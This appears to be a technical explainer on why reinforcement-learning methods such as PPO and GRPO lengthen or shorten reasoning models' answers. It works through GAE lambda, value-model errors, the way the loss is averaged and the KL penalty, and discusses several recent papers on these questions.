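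The missing-EOS penalty can have little effect on early tokens. Suppose the cap is 256 tokens, the value model expects a score of 1 throughout, and a truncated answer scores −10. The last token receives the full difference of −11, but a token 50 steps earlier receives only −0.85 and the first token −0.00002. If the policy overran because it began a list of twenty items at token 20, the penalty does almost nothing to discourage that decision.

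An accurate value model would fix this. Suppose starting the list raises the risk of truncation from 10% to 80%, so the expected score falls from −0.1 to −7.8. With an accurate value model, the token that began the list gets a surprise of −7.7, at full weight. Later surprises average zero, so $\lambda$ affects only the noise in the advantage, not its average.

The value model has to learn these predictions first, and the same fading often affects its training. Many programs train it towards $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$, which for $\lambda < 1$ blends the final reward with the model's earlier predictions. Suppose $\lambda = 0.95$, all predictions start at zero, and the model fits its targets perfectly in every cycle. A prediction made 255 tokens before the final reward then takes about 13 cycles to reach half of that reward, and one made 10,000 tokens before it takes about 500. A real value model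 may learn faster by recognising similar passages at different positions, or more slowly because it never fits its targets perfectly.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained the value model on the final reward alone (equivalent to $\lambda = 1$) instead of the blended target, but kept $\lambda = 0.99$ for the policy's advantages. Training became steadier and converged sooner. With the blended target, the value model's explained variance had quickly approached 1 because the target contained the model's own predictions, even though the policy's training was still unstable. Explained variance shows whether a value model can make up for the fading only if the developer measures it against the actual final reward.

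### A theorem about loss and length

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* contains a theorem that links PPO's loss to the length of an answer. Take an answer of $T$ tokens with a single reward $r$ at the end, and let $\Delta = r - V(s_T)$ be the surprise at the last token. The theorem assumes that:

- $\gamma = 1$, and the value after the end of the answer is zero;
- no surprise before the last token is larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction;
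- $\Delta$ has the same sign as $r$;
- the program averages the loss over the tokens of each answer.

The average loss is then proportional to

$$L_{\text{avg}} \propto \begin{cases} -\dfrac{\Delta}{T(1-\lambda)} + O\!\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}\right) & \text{if } \lambda < 1, \\[8pt] -\Delta + O\!\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon T}{2}\right) & \text{if } \lambda = 1. \end{cases}$$

$O(\cdot)$ marks an error of at most roughly the size of the expression in parentheses. The main term for $\lambda < 1$ comes from the fading weights, which add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$ in a long answer. Dividing by $T$ gives the average.

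With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\Delta = -0.5$, the main term is 0.10 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000. With $\Delta = +0.5$, the values are −0.10 and −0.01. The team concludes that PPO, since it minimises the loss, favours longer answers after a negative reward and shorter ones after a positive reward.

The error term is a weakness, because it doesn't shrink as answers grow. If $\Delta = -0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the main term is guaranteed to exceed the error only below about 500 tokens, and reasoning models often write thousands. However, an exact sum removes the need for this bound. With $\gamma = 1$, the advantages of any answer add up to

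$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{A}_t = \frac{G - V(s_1) - \lambda \hat{A}_1}{1-\lambda},$$

where $G$ is the total reward and $V(s_1)$ the prediction before the first token. In a long answer with smooth predictions, $\hat{A}_1$ is small, so the sum depends mainly on whether the answer did better than the value model expected at the start.

That is a different condition from the sign of the reward. If a reward model gives an answer 2 points when the value model expected 3, the reward is positive but the surprise is −1. The team defends its assumption about signs by arguing that the value model starts near zero and that a penalty keeps each new prediction close to the previous one, so predictions settle between zero and the true reward. But the previous predictions also change, so such a penalty should slow the value model without permanently keeping it from reaching the true reward.

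### From a smaller loss to longer answers

A lower loss for longer answers doesn't by itself make the policy write longer answers. PPO samples the answers first, then computes the gradient with their lengths and advantages fixed. If we added $1000/T$ to each answer's loss, short answers would have much higher losses than long ones, but the gradient would be the same.

What changes the length is the gradient at the points where the policy might stop. Suppose it gives the EOS token a probability $p$ at some point. The EOS token's *logit* is the raw score from which the model computes this probability. Leaving aside clipping and the averaging of the loss, the expected push on that logit is

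$$p(1-p)\,\big(A_{\text{stop}} - A_{\text{continue}}\big),$$

where the two advantages are the averages for stopping and for writing another token.

Suppose every answer scores −0.5, but the value model predicts −0.2 everywhere. Stopping then has an advantage of −0.3. If the policy continues and the answer ends 50 tokens later, the advantage of continuing at $\lambda = 0.95$ is only $-0.3 \times 0.95^{50} \approx -0.02$. Stopping has the lower advantage, so the policy becomes less likely to stop, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

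| Value model's prediction | $\lambda$ | Advantage of stopping | Advantage of continuing | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (too high) | 0.95 | −0.30 | −0.02 | Longer |
| −0.8 (too low) | 0.95 | +0.30 | +0.02 | Shorter |
| −0.5 (correct) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | None |
| −0.2 (too high) | 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 | None |

According to the theorem, answers should get longer after a negative reward, but they do so only in the first row. In the second row, the reward is just as negative, yet answers get shorter because the value model's prediction was too low. The pressure on length comes from a value model that errs in a consistent direction and from credit that fades with distance. It doesn't depend on the division by $T$, and it disappears once the value model's predictions are correct.

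Whitening can prolong the drift. As the value model improves, the advantages under a constant reward shrink towards zero, but dividing them by their standard deviation makes the remaining errors large again. Qi and colleagues saw a similar effect near the end of successful training, when normalised advantages grew while raw ones stayed small. Removing the normalisation gave a comparable training reward and better accuracy on held-out problems. They didn't present this as a test of length drift, but normalisation enlarges small advantages in the same way in both cases.

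### Training on unsolvable problems

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* tested its theorem with a nearly neutral reward. It used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on four olympiad problems that the model always failed. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, with $\lambda = 0.95$ and a cap of 20,000 tokens. The loss fell as answers grew longer during training.

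The team takes the correlation as direct evidence that minimising the loss made the answers longer, but the evidence is weaker than that. A loss averaged over an answer's tokens would fall whenever answers grew, whatever the cause, and it would also fall as the value model learnt to expect −0.5.

A constant reward can't explain why the answers grew. The team says the value model started near zero, so its first predictions were too high, which is the first case in the table. One could test whether this error caused the growth by training the value model alone until it predicts −0.5, and only then training the policy. If answers still grew, errors in the value model would not be the main cause.

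With $\lambda = 1$ on the same four problems, the rewards stayed at −0.5, but the returns, which are the value model's targets, grew exponentially from around step 100. The team attributes this growth to errors in the value model. But in exact arithmetic, the value model's predictions cancel at $\lambda = 1$ and every target equals the final reward, so the cause must lie outside the formula, perhaps in the code or in a per-token KL penalty.

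Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained reasoning models using PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty, and both accuracy and answer length rose. Setting $\lambda = 1$ therefore doesn't in itself make training unstable, and answers can grow even when GAE doesn't decay the final reward. However, the reward depended on correctness, so answers may have grown because longer ones were correct more often.

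The same caution applies to the theorem's other half, that positive rewards shorten answers. When the *Concise Reasoning* team trained on eight problems that the models could sometimes solve, answers became much shorter on four tests:

| Model | Average length before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6,848 tokens | 3,119 tokens | 57.0% | 58.4% |
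| 7 billion parameters | 5,249 tokens | 3,149 tokens | 71.6% | 72.1% |

Both averages rose only because of large gains on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice science test. On the three mathematics tests, both models lost between 1.2 and 3.2 points.

This reward may itself have favoured shorter answers. Before training, the smaller model's correct answers on MATH500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong answers 11,519. Part of that gap must come from hard problems, which produce both longer answers and more mistakes. But if correct answers also tend to be shorter than wrong answers to the same problem, rewarding correctness is enough to shorten the output.

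### Adapting λ to the length of the answer

If fading credit contributes to the drift, a larger $\lambda$ should reduce it, at the price of noisier advantages. Qi and colleagues adopted a formula from earlier work that sets $\lambda$ separately for each answer:

$$\lambda(L) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L},$$

where $L$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\alpha = 0.4$. The final surprise then reaches the start of the answer with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or 0.08, at any length.

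| Answer length $L$ | Weight at fixed 0.95 | Weight at fixed 0.99 | Adapted $\lambda$ | Weight at adapted $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.077 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.077 |
| 256 tokens | 0.000002 | 0.076 | 0.9902 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 tokens | Practically 0 | 0.00004 | 0.9975 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 tokens | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 0.99975 | 0.082 |

The formula gives the usual value of 0.95 for a 50-token answer, so that value suits the short Reddit summaries far better than long reasoning.

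The formula also removes the length effect from the theorem. With $\Delta = -0.5$, the main term of the average loss is 0.20 whether the answer has 100 or 1,000 tokens. The pressure at the stopping point also shrinks. In the example with a prediction of −0.2, the gap between stopping and continuing for another 50 tokens falls from 0.28 to about 0.035 if the answer ends at 1,000 tokens.

Qi and colleagues compared three settings by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve. A sound method should bring the reward on such a small set close to 100%, so failure points to a problem with the optimisation. Each run lasted 1,500 cycles of 1,024 answers. The team also tested the model on AIME 2025 to see whether it was merely memorising the training problems.

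Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but AIME accuracy declined after an early peak. Fixing it at 1 avoided this decline but slowed learning. The adapted $\lambda$ gave faster learning than 1 and a smaller loss of AIME accuracy than 0.99, and the team considered it the best compromise.

These results came after several other fixes to PPO, so they may not apply to ordinary PPO. With PPO's usual clip and $\lambda = 1$, the training reward rose at first and then collapsed. The team replaced the clip with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability, which made training stable at $\lambda = 1$ but not at $\lambda = 0.99$. To make 0.99 work, the team also restricted the value model's predictions to the range of possible rewards and trained the value model on the final reward. The team compared $\lambda$ values on reward and accuracy, so the comparison shows that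 adapting $\lambda$ can help learning but doesn't show that it stops length drift.

### Dividing the loss by the length of the answer

The way a program averages the loss can also create a length effect, even with perfect advantages. PPO's objective has a term for every token, and a program can average these terms within each answer and then across answers (*per-answer averaging*), or across all the tokens in the batch (*per-token averaging*).

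Take two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, in which every token has an advantage of −1:

| Averaging | Weight of each token in the short answer | Weight of each token in the long answer | Long answer's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 50% |
| Per token | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 91% |

Per-answer averaging pushes down each token of the short answer, including its EOS token, ten times as hard as each token of the long one. In the first gradient step, this is equivalent to dividing each answer's advantage by its length, so each token counts as −0.01 in the short mistake and −0.001 in the long one. If both answers were correct, these values would be +0.01 and +0.001. The policy therefore learns to prefer shorter answers when they are correct and longer answers when they are wrong.

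Per-token averaging is closer to the original objective because it gives every token in the batch the same weight. Longer answers have more influence only because they contain more tokens.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias in GRPO, whose published formula averages per answer. They argue that the averaging may have caused part of the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answer length during training, which many researchers took as a sign of improving reasoning. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation. With these changes, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer, and reasoning performance held up.

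Liu, Chen and colleagues also examined several popular open-source PPO programs and found that all of them divided the loss by answer length, which PPO's formula does not do. The practice predates GRPO, and they suspect it came from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every block of text has the same length. The *Concise Reasoning* theorem also divides the loss by answer length. Without that division, the final surprise would contribute about the same amount, $-\Delta/(1-\lambda)$, to the loss of every long answer.

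*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* argues that the bias isn't as simple as Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest, because a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. That is true of the loss value, since the average of 1,000 terms of −1 is the same as the average of 100. But it doesn't answer the argument about gradients, because each token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer.

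The practical importance of the bias is less clear. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training with a simpler method on both right and wrong answers gave longer outputs than training on right answers alone. This fits the predicted effect of wrong answers, but training on them changes more than the averaging. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on only correct or only incorrect answers and found the same performance trends after switching to the corrected version of GRPO, so in that experiment, at least, the length bias didn't account for the differences in performance.

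Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that per-answer averaging has little net effect in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance. They see a stronger effect in group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. In their setup, clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones, so the pressure towards short correct answers dominates. With only the loss function changed, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model wrote longer answers under GRPO and shorter ones under GSPO.

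GSPO divides each answer's loss by its length, and multiplying the loss by that length cancelled the division. The average answer then had 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611 for a 7-billion-parameter text model, and 11,014 instead of 6,757 for a 30-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose, from 11.8% to 14.7% for the smaller model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for the larger one. Per-answer averaging can therefore shorten answers as well as lengthen them, depending on which answers are clipped.

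Per-token averaging doesn't guarantee short answers either. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with per-token averaging and no length penalty. The model averaged over 12,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 and solved 19.5% of the problems. The best version with a length penalty solved 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens.

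### Does GRPO only amplify an existing link?

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, offer a simple account of when GRPO changes length. An answer of $|a_i|$ tokens contains one EOS token and $|a_i|-1$ others. When GRPO reinforces the answer, the ordinary tokens favour continuing and the EOS token favours stopping. The team subtracts the second effect from the first and adds up the result over a group of $N$ answers. Since GRPO's advantages $A_i$ sum to zero within a group, the net pressure towards longer answers is

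$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,|a_i| = N\sigma\,(L_{\text{cor}} - L_{\text{inc}}).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong rewards, and $L_{\text{cor}}$ and $L_{\text{inc}}$ are the average lengths of correct and incorrect answers. If four of eight answers are correct, $\sigma$ is 0.5. If the correct ones average 600 tokens and the incorrect ones 900, $\Phi$ is −1,200 and answers should shrink. If the averages were swapped, answers should grow. Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO does not inherently favour any length and only amplifies any existing link between length and correctness in the policy's answers.

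This seems to contradict Liu, Chen and colleagues, but Han and colleagues use per-token averaging, so the bias from dividing by answer length is absent from the start. With per-answer averaging, the same count becomes

$$\Phi_{\text{per answer}} = -2\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_i}{|a_i|}.$$

Suppose a group contains two correct answers of 500 tokens each and two wrong answers of 100 and 900 tokens. Correct and wrong answers have the same average length, so $\Phi$ is zero. The per-answer version is +0.014, which favours longer answers. Almost all of this pressure comes from the wrong answer of 100 tokens. If all the correct answers had one length and all the wrong ones another, the two versions would have the same sign. The amplifier account therefore often holds under per-answer averaging too, but not always.

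The count is also rough, because the EOS token may have almost no chance of appearing in the middle of a sentence, so reinforcing an ordinary word there hardly affects length. A stricter count would weight each ordinary token by the probability of stopping at that point. If that probability were the same everywhere, the weighted count would still have the same sign as $\Phi$.

The result also assumes that every answer contains an EOS token and that the advantages sum to zero. Truncated answers have no EOS token, so they need separate treatment. Han and colleagues note that GRPO nearly always gives them a negative advantage, which discourages further growth in length. GRPO makes the advantages sum to zero within each group, but a value model does not ensure this. Answer length can therefore drift under PPO if the value model errs consistently, even when correct and wrong answers are equally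 long.

### The KL penalty as a charge on length

PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty at every token, so the total penalty tends to grow with the length of the answer. If the policy's log-ratio to the reference model averages 0.02 per token and $\beta = 0.05$, an answer of 100 tokens loses 0.1 points and one of 1,000 tokens loses 1 point. Extra text then increases the total reward only if it adds more than 0.001 points per token to the score before the penalty.

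The KL penalty applies only where the policy has drifted from the reference model. If the two are identical, the penalty is zero, however long the answers are. With a neutral reward and exact optimisation, the penalty would therefore leave the reference model's lengths unchanged. It favours shorter answers only when something else, such as a reward for a certain style, makes the policy differ from the reference model throughout the answer.

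The KL penalty can even discourage a policy from stopping much earlier than its reference model would. If the reference model gives the EOS token a probability of 1% at some point and the policy gives it 50%, stopping there has a log-ratio of 3.9 and lowers the reward by about 0.2 points, as much as nearly 200 more tokens would at the average drift in the example.

GAE also weakens the effect of the KL penalty on length until the value model learns to predict that penalty. At $\lambda = 0.95$, most of the penalty in an early token's advantage comes from the next 20 or so tokens. The total KL penalty for 1,000 more tokens affects the decision to continue only through the value model's predictions.

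In one experiment, the KL penalty seems to have shortened answers. *Concise Reasoning* trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems. Every answer scored zero, so all the advantages were zero and only the KL term remained. The model soon produced answers of fewer than 80 tokens, which the paper attributes to the lower KL penalty on short answers. However, the plot's label refers to the minimum answer length, so the typical answer may not have become that short.

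The explanation is also doubtful because GRPO usually puts the KL term in the loss and averages it over tokens, so a longer answer doesn't automatically incur a larger penalty. If training started from the reference model, the KL term was also already at its minimum and didn't push the policy to change. Numerical noise or the way the program estimated the KL divergence could have started the drift. Repeating the run without the KL term would show whether the penalty was responsible, and repeating it with PPO would directly test the effect of summing the penalty over tokens.
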